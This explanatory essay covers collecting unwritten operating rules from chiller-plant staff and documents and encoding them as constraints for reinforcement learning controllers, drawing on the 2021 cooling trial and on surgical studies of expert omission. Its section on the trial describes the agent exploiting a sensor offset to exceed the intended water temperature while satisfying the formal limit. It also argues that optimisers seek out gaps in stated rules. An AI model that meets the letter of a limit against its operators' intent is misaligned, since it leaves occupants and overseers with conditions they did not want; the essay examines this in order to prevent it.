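# Turning informal operating rules into formal constraints for reinforcement learning controllers

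## What the controller must be told and where the rules are kept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from data on what followed its earlier ones. Its designers define a number, called the reward, and the agent searches for a way of acting that makes the reward large. Engineers have tried the method on cooling plants, power systems and factory lines, often to save energy. Such equipment has operating rules, such as how cold the water may get or how often a motor may start. Some of these rules are written down, but many are not. The agent follows only the rules that someone has turned into exact limits on the commands it may send or on the sensor readings that may follow.

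### A chiller plant in the terms of reinforcement learning

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two loops of pipe that exchange heat but no water. Pumps in the chilled water loop send cold water to the building, where it absorbs heat, and then back to the chillers. The chillers sit between the loops and use a compressor to move heat from the colder water to the warmer, much as a refrigerator does. The condenser water loop carries that heat outdoors to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The towers cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on the weather and is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporation alone.

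Reducing the power one machine in the plant draws often increases the power another draws. Colder condenser water takes more fan power in the towers and less compressor power in the chillers. Chilled water has a similar trade-off, which *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) works through for a small simulated plant. Warming the chilled water made the chiller about 3% more efficient per kelvin, but warmer water has to flow faster to carry the same heat, and pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. The best temperature fell from about 7.75 °C at light load to about 5.6 °C at heavy load. An engineer can write a decent rule for one such trade-off, but writing good rules for a dozen at once, in all weather, is much harder, and that is the main argument for letting an agent learn.

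*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent of this kind, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran on two real plants in 2021. Every five minutes the agent received a *state*, a list of 50 readings such as temperatures, flows and which machines were on. It then output an *action*, a list of 12 values that included a water temperature for each chiller and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The *reward* was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. A *policy* is a mapping from any state to an action, and learning means improving the policy. The reward did not account for damp air in a clinic or wear on a compressor, so rules had to cover them.

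### Setpoints and the loops beneath them

The agent in the trial chose setpoints, which are target values for other controllers to reach. It did not move valves or set motor speeds itself. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy. At the top, supervisory control picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. Below it, each local loop holds one measured value at its setpoint. For example, when a supervisory agent sets the target for water leaving a chiller to 44°F (about 7°C), a local loop changes the compressor speed until the water reaches that temperature.

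The two levels also work at different speeds. If new setpoints arrive before a loop has settled on the last one, the temperature or pressure it controls can start to oscillate, so ASHRAE advises waiting longer than the settling time between changes. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control designs, likewise defines a supervisory action as a setpoint that lies between a lower and an upper bound and is revised once every N steps of the lower level's faster clock, where N is much larger than 1.

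Before an agent is installed, a rule-based program handles supervisory control. In cooling plants, engineers call this program the sequence of operations. It determines when each machine starts and stops and which setpoint each one gets. It usually stays installed as a fallback and resumes control if the agent fails or is switched off.

### The constrained problem

Luo and colleagues state the agent's task as an optimisation problem with two sets of limits:

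$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_{t}\le y\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad c_{s}(s_{t},\dots,s_{T_{c}})\le u$$

The first part selects the policy π with the highest expected total reward. Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and the total is an expected value because weather and building load vary by chance. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets a designer give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. T is the horizon, the point where the sum stops. For the trial, the team set γ to 1 and looked 15 minutes ahead, partly because facility managers find a fixed window easier to understand than a discount.

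The rest of the line gives the rules. The action a<sub>t</sub> must be between x and y, inclusive, and a limit of this kind is called an *action constraint*. At one of the two sites, for example, a chiller's temperature setpoint had to be between 40 and 52°F. Software can check such a limit before the command is sent, so the agent can always obey it.

The last term is an *observation constraint*. The function c<sub>s</sub> reduces the sensor readings up to a second horizon, T<sub>c</sub>, to one number, such as the highest value that a certain thermometer reaches, and u is the upper limit on that number. When the command goes out, the agent can only predict whether the number will stay within the limit, and its prediction may be wrong. The two horizons may differ because an action can affect energy use and temperature readings on different time scales.

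Whether a temperature limit applies to the controller's command or to a sensor reading can change what the plant does. In the trial, the thermometer in the common supply pipe had an upper limit of 45°F, and the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the pipe thermometer read 43°F. The agent learned that it could command 47°F and stay within the limit, which saved energy. A 45°F cap on the command would have prevented this. The saving is real only if the pipe thermometer was the accurate one. If it read low, the agent was supplying warmer water than the managers wanted while still satisfying the formal rule.

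### Where the rules are before an agent arrives

Published standards are the obvious place to start. ASHRAE (2021), an addendum to Guideline 36, gives complete control sequences for chilled water plants and explains many of the clauses in a commentary. ASHRAE's *High-Performance Sequences of Operation for HVAC Systems* (2024) is the most recent edition of the guideline. Compliance is voluntary, and the 2021 text leaves many values blank for someone else to fill in. It refers the engineer to the manufacturer for a chiller's minimum water flow and for the load below which the chiller begins to cycle on and off. Owners find such limits in manuals and sometimes in the conditions of a warranty.

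Other values come from tests on site. To find the highest pressure setpoint, a contractor opens the valves, adjusts the pumps until they just deliver the design flow, and notes the pressure reading. Cooling tower fans can shake the tower at certain speeds, and ASHRAE recommends that the contractor find those speeds and block them in the fan drive's software. An engineer who later reads only the plant's main control program will not see that rule.

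The program also contains many rules of its own. In the ASHRAE sequences, a plant that has shut down stays off for at least 15 minutes, and each combination of running chillers normally has to run for at least 15 minutes before the next change. The sequences also include interlocks, which block one step until another has happened. The first chiller may start only after the pumps are confirmed to be running, and the valve that sends water past the towers must never be open while the tower fans run. A switch at the chiller room entrance locks the chillers off, either at the highest priority in the system or through its own wiring.

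Alarm limits are weaker rules. When a tower basin stays below 38°F for five minutes, the operators get an alarm, and below 36°F they get a more urgent one. The alarms don't prevent anything, but they record the point at which somebody thought a person should take notice, so they are worth reading for anyone who has to guess at an unwritten limit.

Habit is another source of rules. One step in the ASHRAE sequences cuts the running chillers to 75% of their load before another one starts. According to the commentary, this protected older chillers from tripping and has often proven unnecessary on modern ones, and the advice to the engineer is "Leave it if unsure." Presumably a fair number of site rules survive for the same reason. Other habits have no number attached until someone works one out on site. For example, isolation valves have to open "slowly", and a technician determines in the field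 how slowly.

Whether a rule still applies after an agent takes over depends on where the rule is kept. An agent that sends only setpoints cannot change the blocked speeds in a fan drive or the wiring of an emergency switch, so these keep working. In the trial, the building management system, the computer system that runs the plant's equipment, also made its own safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on. The rules that could be lost are those in the supervisory logic that the agent replaces and those that people know but have never written down.

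The rules an agent must be given vary between plants, and minimum lift is a good example. Lift is the difference between the temperature of the water leaving the condenser and that of the chilled water supply. Except for some newer designs, chillers need a minimum lift to keep up their internal pressure. Most chillers have a built-in loop that maintains it, but for the rest the plant's program has to do so. Colder condenser water reduces lift and usually saves energy, so an agent rewarded for saving energy will lower the lift to the limit. If the chiller has no built-in loop, somebody has to know the rule and write it down for the agent.

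### Rules the existing controller could not break

The existing controller also follows many rules that nobody has listed, because its designers never gave it the option of breaking them. In the data that Luo and colleagues show, the existing controller held the condenser water temperature at one fixed setpoint, while the agent varied it. A controller that never changes a setpoint needs no rule about how far or how often it may change, but such a rule matters once an agent can revise the setpoint every five minutes.

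A constant can also encode an operating rule. For one common type of chiller, the ASHRAE sequences calculate the load at which another machine should start, and never set it below 45% of the running capacity. The commentary explains that with two equal chillers, starting the second any earlier would leave each less than 22.5% loaded. The 0.45 in the program therefore reflects the designers' view of how lightly a chiller should run. An agent that can pick any number of chillers from zero to three has no such formula limiting its choice.

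Some rules work only in combination with others. For a plant with two 200-ton screw chillers, the same sequences start the second machine when the load rises past 160 tons and stop it when the load falls below 160 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW.) With a single threshold, a load hovering around 160 tons could switch the machine on and off repeatedly. ASHRAE accepts the single threshold because the 15-minute minimum run time prevents this, and because the load in most buildings drifts one way for hours before it turns. An agent whose rules included the threshold but not the run time would lack that protection.

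The existing controller is an imperfect record of good practice. In the trial, it too sometimes exceeded limits that the managers had set for the agent. But much of its good behavior comes from its narrow range of choices, and an agent with a wider range will not inherit that behavior. Practitioners (the operators, facility managers and engineers who know the plant) may never have had to put the rules behind it into words. An unstated rule is one that practitioners follow, or would enforce if necessary, but have not put into words.

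### The cooling trial of 2021

The trial grew out of earlier work on Google's own data centres, where Chervonyi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning had cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Commercial buildings were harder because the agent now had to manage several chillers, and demand rose and fell as people came and went. Trane provided the building management system and the existing controllers that the team compared with the agent. The two sites were a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

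At each site, the agent and the existing controller alternated days for three months. One site's results run from 19 July to 1 November 2021. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover to keep the previous controller's lingering effects out of the next one's results. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and about 13% less at the commercial building.

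These measurements come from working plants and include a sensible comparison, whereas Luo and colleagues note that most research on the subject stays in simulation. The team had also tuned the existing controllers beforehand, which if anything made the gain look smaller. But the measurements cover only two sites over part of one year. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and the controller has few options, so a full summer might have produced a lower figure. All the authors worked for the three companies involved.

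The saving also depends a good deal on how good the old rules were. In the simulations of *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, an agent that chose the condenser water setpoint and the number of chillers did only 1.3% better than a well-tuned rule, and had learned practically the same rule by itself. That plant was small and its agent had two decisions to make, while the trial's agent had twelve. Still, a plant owner who has the existing controller tuned first may get much of the promised saving from the tuning alone.

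Trane Technologies (2026), a partner in the 2021 trial, announced in August that it had developed a predictive control system, which optimises against a learned forecast of how the building will behave, and claimed savings of up to 19% in early testing. The 2021 trial is still useful because the team counted the rules. From past experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, they arrived at 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints, 83 limits in all for an action of 12 values. They wrote each one as an inequality, and the agent discarded any candidate action that broke a limit or that it predicted would break one. When the agent began using the list, some rules contradicted each other and others were tighter than the plant needed, so the team and Trane had to correct it. Neither site had such a list before the trial.

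## Why practitioners leave rules unstated

Compiling the list of 83 limits in the cooling trial took many discussions with people who already knew the plants well. Luo and colleagues say the central difficulty was that a facility manager can easily tell whether a particular situation breaks a rule, but can hardly list all the possible rules in advance, least of all in mathematical form. The managers had never had to think about their plants that way, and the team describes the list as made "to the best of everyone's knowledge."

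### Judging a case and listing the rules

Suppose a manager sees 48°F supply water on a humid afternoon and says it is too warm. That judgement covers one combination of readings. To turn it into a limit, someone has to find out whether 47°F would also have been too warm, whether 48°F would be fine on a dry morning, and how long the water can stay at that temperature before anyone objects. The manager may have no answer ready, because running the plant has never required one. Similarly, most people can immediately hear that a sentence in their native language is wrong, but few can state the grammar rule it breaks.

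The manager can tell that some constraint c<sub>s</sub> ≤ u has been violated without being able to specify the function c<sub>s</sub> or the limit u. Showing the manager more cases helps only slowly, because each answer settles just one combination of 50 sensor readings and 12 action values, and there are far too many combinations to show.

The team knew that small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable. One way to express this is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs, but the team also found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. A manager may be able to say that one degree too warm is tolerable and five degrees is not, but not how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth.

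Practitioners can recognise a violation only when it is visible in the situation at hand, and some rules concern a longer history. The chillers in the trial, for example, had to share the running time in proportion over several weeks, which nobody can check from one afternoon's readings. Somebody also has to be watching. The developers and Trane could each switch the agent off by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, so they could use their judgement without having to state a rule. But the agent made a new decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and few plants could spare a person to judge each one.

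### Why the rules go unsaid

Some rules are hard to state because the skill behind them has become automatic. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up such tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples is that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega et al., 2008) gives the psychological explanation. Beginners know facts about a task and can recite them. With years of practice, they come to perform the task faster and largely without awareness, and they lose access to the separate steps. An operator who hears that a pump sounds wrong may be unable to explain the judgment for the same reason.

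Other rules are easy to put into words, but nobody has had a reason to do it. *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment* contrasts two uses of the term "tacit". The sociologist Harry Collins uses it for expertise that may be impossible to verbalise, while Cambrosio and Keating also include what people could say but leave unsaid, perhaps because it seems trivial or widely known. At a cooling plant, nobody would switch a tower on and off every five minutes all afternoon, so nobody has had to say how often is too often. Because no one would break such a rule, no alarm or argument reminds the manager of it. The manager could probably answer a direct question at once, but the engineer doing the interview may not know enough to ask it.

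The manager may never have known the rules built into the equipment or the existing program. The contractor who blocked certain fan speeds in a drive, for example, may have left years ago. More interviews will not recover these rules, so someone has to read the program and the drive settings.

Managers also leave out exceptions because no list of them could be complete, not because they have forgotten them. John McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the impossibility of listing every condition on which an ordinary statement depends. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars must be present, unbroken and the right size for the rowlocks, and a reader can always add more conditions. Similarly, "Keep the supply water at or below 45°F" needs exceptions for when the plant restarts after a power cut, a technician removes the thermometer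 to recalibrate it, or the building closes for a week. The exception for a closed building needs its own exception if the building has a server room.

McCarthy proposed letting a reasoner assume that nothing unusual stands in the way unless it has information to the contrary. People do this all day, and it mostly works because they notice when something unusual happens. A controller has only its sensor readings, so a technician holding its thermometer may register as a sudden change in water temperature.

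Different reasons for leaving rules unstated call for different work. Patient questioning can recover many of the rules that have become automatic and most of those that seemed too obvious to mention. Reading code and settings recovers the rules that the machinery enforces. Where the exceptions are endless, no list of them will be complete, so the plant needs a way to hand control back when circumstances fall outside those the rules were written for.

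### The bottleneck in expert systems

Programmers met this difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s when they built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying explicit rules. The best-known example is Mycin, which dealt with medical diagnosis and prescription. Knowledge engineers interviewed the specialists and wrote the rules, which took more time than any other part of development. This became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a phrase usually credited to Edward Feigenbaum. Chao also calls the step "a major bottleneck" in *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, a dissertation that compared four elicitation methods in an experiment with 24 people.

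Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that systems like Mycin hold knowledge specialised for a single task, and that even the written rules often do not specify where that knowledge stops being valid. A rule could therefore be correct for the cases the specialist had in mind and wrong for others, without its wording indicating which cases it covered.

Reinforcement learning removes part of the bottleneck. The agent in the cooling trial could learn from data how to balance tower fans against compressors, so nobody had to explain it. But people still had to supply the limits, and a missing limit does more damage than a missing piece of advice. When an expert system lacks a rule, it reaches no conclusion or a poor one, which the doctor using it can ignore. An agent without a constraint treats the forbidden action as permitted and carries it out unless something else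 in the plant stops it.

### How much experts omit

The best measurements of what experts leave out come from surgery, where teachers have to explain procedures to trainees. Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, to junior doctors who were watching. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the recordings with them using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods for recovering knowledge that experts omit. The team used the interviews to make one checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decision points, then checked the film transcripts against both.

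| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeons earned credit in the first column for saying what to do, and in the second only if they explained how to do it. (The article gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but the percentages fit 16.) One decision point was how much the surgeon can push without causing harm, which is very similar to the limits a controller needs.

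These percentages may make the surgeons look better or worse than they should. The checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so a step that all three also left out of the interviews does not count as an omission. However, the 26 steps include obtaining the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works, which a teacher might skip because every junior doctor knows about them. The researchers attribute the omissions to automatic skill, but their design cannot distinguish steps omitted for that reason from steps that seemed too obvious to mention. They also note that they filmed each surgeon only once, used a single analyst, and found no accepted standard list for comparison.

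In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) compared films of three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the airway through the front of the neck, with a list of 46 steps that three other surgeons helped establish. While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14), 51% of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73% of the decision steps (3.6 of 5). They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% when prompted. Prompting helped, but a third of the steps were still missing, so a careful interview with one expert does not guarantee a complete set of rules.

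In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to place an emergency shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, went through cognitive task analysis. The four who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Surgeons who had the instruments at hand described the steps more completely, which suggests that the right surroundings are enough to help experts recall some of what they leave out.

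### Where the figure of 70% comes from

The claim that experts omit about 70% also appears outside these studies. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states it as a general fact about the decisions experts make in complex tasks. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) repeats it for medical experts and cites a 2006 publication by Elen and Clark. If that citation is right, the figure predates all three surgical studies.

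The studies roughly agree with the 70% figure, as long as it refers to decisions. Surgeons omitted nearly 70% of decisions for the shunt, 73% for the cricothyrotomy and, averaging the three surgeons, about 65% for the colonoscopy. These rates are based on four, three and three surgeons respectively. For actions, the evidence suggests an omission rate closer to half. Richard Clark, of the University of Southern California, is an author of all three studies, the course description and the 2006 publication, so the agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had found it. The shunt study also found cognitive task analysis about 70% more complete and accurate than free recall, a separate figure from the omission rate.

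Evidence from a handful of surgeons applies only partly to the people who run a cooling plant. Both groups make experienced judgements from many cues at once, and the decisions the surgeons omitted are the part of the evidence most like operating rules. The figures for explaining how to do something transfer poorly, because much of that is manual technique, which an agent that sends setpoints doesn't need. The surgeons also described a procedure from beginning to end, so each step could remind them of the next. A manager who has to list everything that must never happen has no such sequence to follow, which may make the omissions worse. However, an engineer can read a plant's control program and operating logs without asking anyone.

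Even within medicine, Zehnder and colleagues doubt that knowledge collected in one setting will hold in all others, and they expect doctors, nurses and therapists to describe the same work differently. They also report a study of neonatal intensive care nurses, which found that 36% of the cues the nurses used to correctly recognise early sepsis were in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. Of these results, this is the closest to the plant engineer's problem, because it compares what practitioners act on with what the documents contain.

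A plant manager's first unaided account will probably miss a large share of the decisions that matter, quite possibly most of them. But the 70% figure can't be used to correct the trial's count of 83 limits. Dividing 83 by 0.3 gives 277, which is meaningless because the 83 limits were not anyone's first unaided account. Luo and colleagues give no omission rate, since calculating one would have required a complete list, which nobody had.

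### Why an optimising agent makes omissions matter more

A plant can run for years on unwritten rules without much harm, because its operators and control program rarely come close to breaking them. The trial's team had less than a year of records from the existing controller, and many of the commands in them never changed. Such records contain little evidence of what other commands would do. Early versions of the team's model often predicted energy use from the state of the plant alone, without using the proposed action.

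The agent searched much more widely. At each step it checked up to about 100,000 candidate actions against the limits. From those that passed, it usually sent the one with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explored instead, choosing at random with better odds for actions that looked efficient and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus favoured actions with little data behind them, often ones that no operator at the site had ever had to judge.

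A short argument shows why a search of this kind tends to find the gaps in a list. The feasible set is the set of actions that satisfy every rule at a given moment. Let F be the feasible set under all the rules that practitioners would enforce, and F′ the larger set under the rules that somebody wrote down. If R(a) is the predicted reward of action a, then

$$\max_{a\in F'}R(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in F}R(a)$$

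because every action in F is also in F′. Whenever the left side is strictly greater, the action that looks best to the agent breaks an unstated rule. Suppose that one action in 1,000 breaks such a rule. A controller that chose at random would hit it once in 1,000 decisions, while an optimiser picks it every time it promises the lowest energy use. Many operating rules do cost energy, since they keep a machine running longer or the water colder than the immediate load requires, and these are the rules an energy-saving agent gains by breaking.

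The trial's agent also allowed for uncertainty in its constraint predictions by staying further from a limit when its models' predictions differed. But it predicted only energy and the 24 observation constraints on the list, so it had no forecast or safety margin for a quantity that nobody had thought to limit.

Stated limits can become inadequate as well. If energy use keeps falling as a setpoint rises, the best permitted value is the limit itself. In the trial, the agent at times tried to bring the supply water as close as it could to the 45°F maximum for this reason. But where two machines trade off power use, as the tower fans and the compressors do, the best value may lie well inside the permitted range.

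A manager who gives 45°F as the maximum water temperature may assume the plant will normally run at 42°F and reach 45°F only on a few bad afternoons. An agent may hold the water at 45°F for weeks. The manager never said how long the water could stay there, or how much margin to leave for a thermometer that reads low, because neither question came up under the old controller. Whoever writes down a limit should therefore ask whether the plant could run at that value for a month.

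## Collecting the rules from people and documents

Elicitation, the structured collection of knowledge from practitioners, goes faster if it starts with documents. Operators have little time to spare, and an engineer who has read nothing will use it on questions that a manual could answer. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives an example from research on people who interpret aerial photographs. The researchers began the interviews only after analyzing the basic terms, because asking an expert "What is limestone?" would have made no sense.

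### Reading the documents

| Document | What it yields | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Control program | Thresholds, timers, fixed setpoints | The reasons for them, and any limit the program never came near |
| Interlock list and wiring diagrams | Required order of steps, conditions that block a start | Steps that operators put in order by habit |
| Alarm list | Values at which someone wanted a warning | How long operators tolerate the value, and which alarms they ignore |
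| Manufacturer's manual | Minimum flow, minimum load, permitted starts per hour | How the machine behaves at this site after years of wear |
| Warranty or service contract | Conditions that would end the cover | Limits that protect occupants and not the machine |
| Published standard | Tested sequences and the hazards behind them | The site's own values |
| Incident reports and work orders | Rules that someone broke, and what followed | Trouble that an operator quietly corrected, and events that have yet to happen |

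Published limits can be looser than the ones a site uses. The timers in the ASHRAE sequences would let a chiller switch on and off about four times in two hours, but in the cooling trial Luo and colleagues had to keep each chiller to once in two hours. Copying the ASHRAE timers would have let the agent switch the chillers far too often.

Some working knowledge could never appear in an official document. Hoffman tells of a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no take-offs until after lunch. He also notes that engineers in process control bend mandated procedures to get their work done. Nobody may be following some of the written rules, so the engineer building the controller should ask whether people follow each one before passing it to the agent.

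It helps to enter every candidate rule in a register, with its source, the reason for it, the conditions under which it applies and the person who can change it. The entry should also name the sensor and the unit, because a limit of 45 is a very different temperature in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. When Luo and colleagues checked their data, they found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraint definitions.

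Hoffman suggests leaving a site's standard operating procedures unread at first if the analyst wants to use them later as a check. A plant engineer could do the same with last year's incident reports. If the reports contain 20 rules and the interviews have already produced 12 of them, the interviews recovered about 60% of that kind of rule. The share is probably lower for other kinds, since people remember incidents better than routine, but the 60% figure is at least measured at the plant itself.

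### Interviewing about one incident

The critical decision method is an interview about a single real event. According to *Critical Decision Method* on Gary Klein's website, Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 with fire crew commanders, in a project for the US Army. The interviewer asks the practitioner to describe what happened, not to state rules, and the two of them go back over the event several times in more detail. The method has spread widely in medicine, where the review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* counted 36 studies that used it.

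Interviewers begin by choosing an incident. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to a related method from the US health research agency AHRQ, recommends choosing emergencies and other rare or challenging events, and interviewing the person who made the main decisions. For collecting rules, a good choice is a time when the operator overruled the control program, because the operator must have had a reason.

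Suppose an operator chooses to describe a September evening in a building with restaurants and a clinic. She stopped chiller 2 as the shops closed, the supply water warmed up, and the clinic phoned to complain. She tells the story once without interruption.

The interviewer then builds a timeline and reads it back for correction. Chiller 2 stopped at 17:10, the supply water passed 45°F at 17:25, an attempt to restart the chiller failed at 17:40, and the clinic phoned at 18:05. Hearing this, the operator adds that she normally checks the restaurants' bookings before she stops a chiller, but forgot that evening. A candidate rule is therefore to keep both chillers on before a large booking. To follow it, the agent would need the booking calendar, which is not among its sensor readings.

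The interviewer then probes each entry by asking what information the operator used, where it came from and how the case compared with typical ones. Asked why she thought one chiller would be enough, the operator says the load was under 300 tons and normally keeps falling after five o'clock. The candidate rule is to stop chiller 2 only if the load is under 300 tons and is expected to stay there for the next two hours. Asked why the chiller didn't restart, she says it never does within half an hour of a stop, so the agent must treat a stopped chiller as unavailable for 30 minutes.

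In the last pass, the interviewer changes one fact at a time and asks "what if":

- "What if the clinic had been closed?" She would have let the water reach 48°F. The 45°F limit therefore applies only while the clinic is open, and a limit of 48°F applies at other times.
- "What if chiller 1 had just come back from repair?" She would have left both machines on until morning. The candidate rule is to keep a second chiller running for the first night after a repair.
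- "What would a new operator have done at 17:40?" Kept pressing start, she says, and overheated the motor. The agent needs a limit on repeated start attempts.

One evening has produced six candidate rules, all of which still need checking. The 300 tons, for instance, may be chiller 1's rated capacity or only her habit. Hoffman also offers a shortened version, the Recent Case Walkthrough, which has the timeline and the probes but no "what if" questions. It suits a first meeting, but an engineer who wants limits needs the "what if" questions because they show where the operator's decision would have changed.

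Each interview covers few events. *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), the Naturalistic Decision Making Association's collection of success stories submitted by practitioners, includes a hospital project in which 14 such interviews yielded 23 incidents. Because the method focuses on unusual events, it can also miss the rules that keep routine operations running normally.

### Interviewing about the whole job

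Applied cognitive task analysis covers more of the routine. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) developed it for the US Navy in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, as a quicker method that course designers could learn without research training. It consists of three interviews. In one, the *task diagram*, the practitioner breaks the job into three to six steps and marks those that need the most judgement. A chiller operator might divide a summer day into checking the forecast, starting machines ahead of the load, holding the water temperature and shutting machines down in the evening. The operator might then mark the starting and shutting down as the steps that need the most judgement.

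In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer then asks what experienced people notice and do at the marked steps. The questions below follow the method's probes, but the answers are invented.

| Probe | Chiller operator's answer | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|
| When did the equipment point one way and your judgement another? | "The flow meter sticks. If it hasn't moved in ten minutes, I ignore it." | Treat a flow reading that has not changed for 10 minutes as missing |
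| When did you notice that something was amiss? | "Chiller 2 starts to hum at low load when the tower water is warm." | Raise the minimum load for chiller 2 when condenser water is above 80°F |
| When did you have to improvise? | "The grid asked us to cut power, so I let the water drift up for an hour." | Allow a higher supply temperature for one hour after a grid request |
| Do you have any tricks of the trade? | "I run two tower fans slowly instead of one fast." | None: this saves energy, and the agent can learn it from data |

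The last row matters because practitioners mix limits with advice. If the engineer turns an efficiency habit into a constraint, the agent can never replace it with something better. The engineer can tell the two apart by asking what would go wrong if somebody did the opposite. If the only consequence is a higher bill, the habit isn't a constraint.

In the third interview, the *simulation interview*, the interviewer presents a difficult scenario and asks the practitioner what they would do at each point. The analyst then makes a table of the difficult judgements, why each is difficult, the common errors, and the cues and strategies people use. An engineer collecting rules can add a column for the limit each judgement implies.

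### How well the interviews work

Militello and colleagues tested their method with 23 graduate students who were new to both this kind of interview and the jobs they would study. Twelve studied fire crew commanders, and 11 studied Navy electronic warfare technicians, who identify radar and other signals. Every student attended a two-hour introduction, and roughly half also had six hours of training in the three interviews. The others chose their own way of questioning the experts. Each student led one interview and observed another.

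The students who used the method collected useful material. Expert reviewers judged that 95% of the content of their firefighting tables and 90% of the content of their Navy tables was knowledge that only highly experienced people would have. But these students differed little from the untrained students, who had devised their own questions. The groups were small and individual students varied a lot. The untrained students had also learned to fill in the results table, and some may have used its headings as an interview guide. The study therefore supports preparing an interview with some structure, but it gives little reason to prefer these three interviews to a sensible list of questions.

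The interviewer's knowledge of the field seems to have mattered more. Students turned their notes into learning objectives for a course, and a reviewer rated 92% of the objectives as accurate for firefighting but only 54% for electronic warfare. The Navy technicians' vocabulary was so unfamiliar that students often used the wrong words, though the reviewers could sometimes tell what they meant. An agent can't infer the intended meaning, so if an engineer confuses supply water with return water, the agent gets the wrong limit.

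In a later project, engineers interviewed their own colleagues, which removes most of the vocabulary problem. *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (Gore, Banks and McDowall, 2018) describes how three psychologists trained 25 engineering professionals at a company that makes petroleum additives. Three took part in a pilot, and the other 22 had 21 hours of training over three months. A task diagram took up to half an hour and a knowledge audit up to two hours.

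Some problems arose because the participants already knew each other. In one group, the answers were monosyllabic and at times condescending, which the participants put down to differences in status and seniority. Gore and colleagues advise pairing people who don't normally work together, because close colleagues skip questions whose answers seem obvious. They also recommend listening first, then summarising aloud, and only then writing, since an interviewer who writes throughout is more likely to miss something. Several engineers were surprised at how much they relied on their senses. They had noticed peculiar smells in the morning and adjusted the process in time to save a batch. An agent can't follow a rule that depends on smell without a suitable sensor, so the plant must either install a sensor or let the operator take over.

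The engineers found the method useful, and checks with other experts at the company supported the results. But Gore and colleagues had no long-term measure of whether novices learned more and no outside benchmark. NDMA lists what appears to be the same project as having 32 participants.

Both studies collected knowledge for training courses, where an incomplete list still helps the trainee. Neither measured how much the interviews missed. Militello and colleagues tried to count the items that students had in common but gave up, because one might write "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke". They suspected that their quicker method gathers less than the longer ones it was meant to replace.

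### Rules that no incident has revealed

Operators can describe only what they have seen or can imagine, but an agent may combine commands in ways nobody has tried. Hazard analysis starts from the commands rather than from operators' experience. Analysts use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed.

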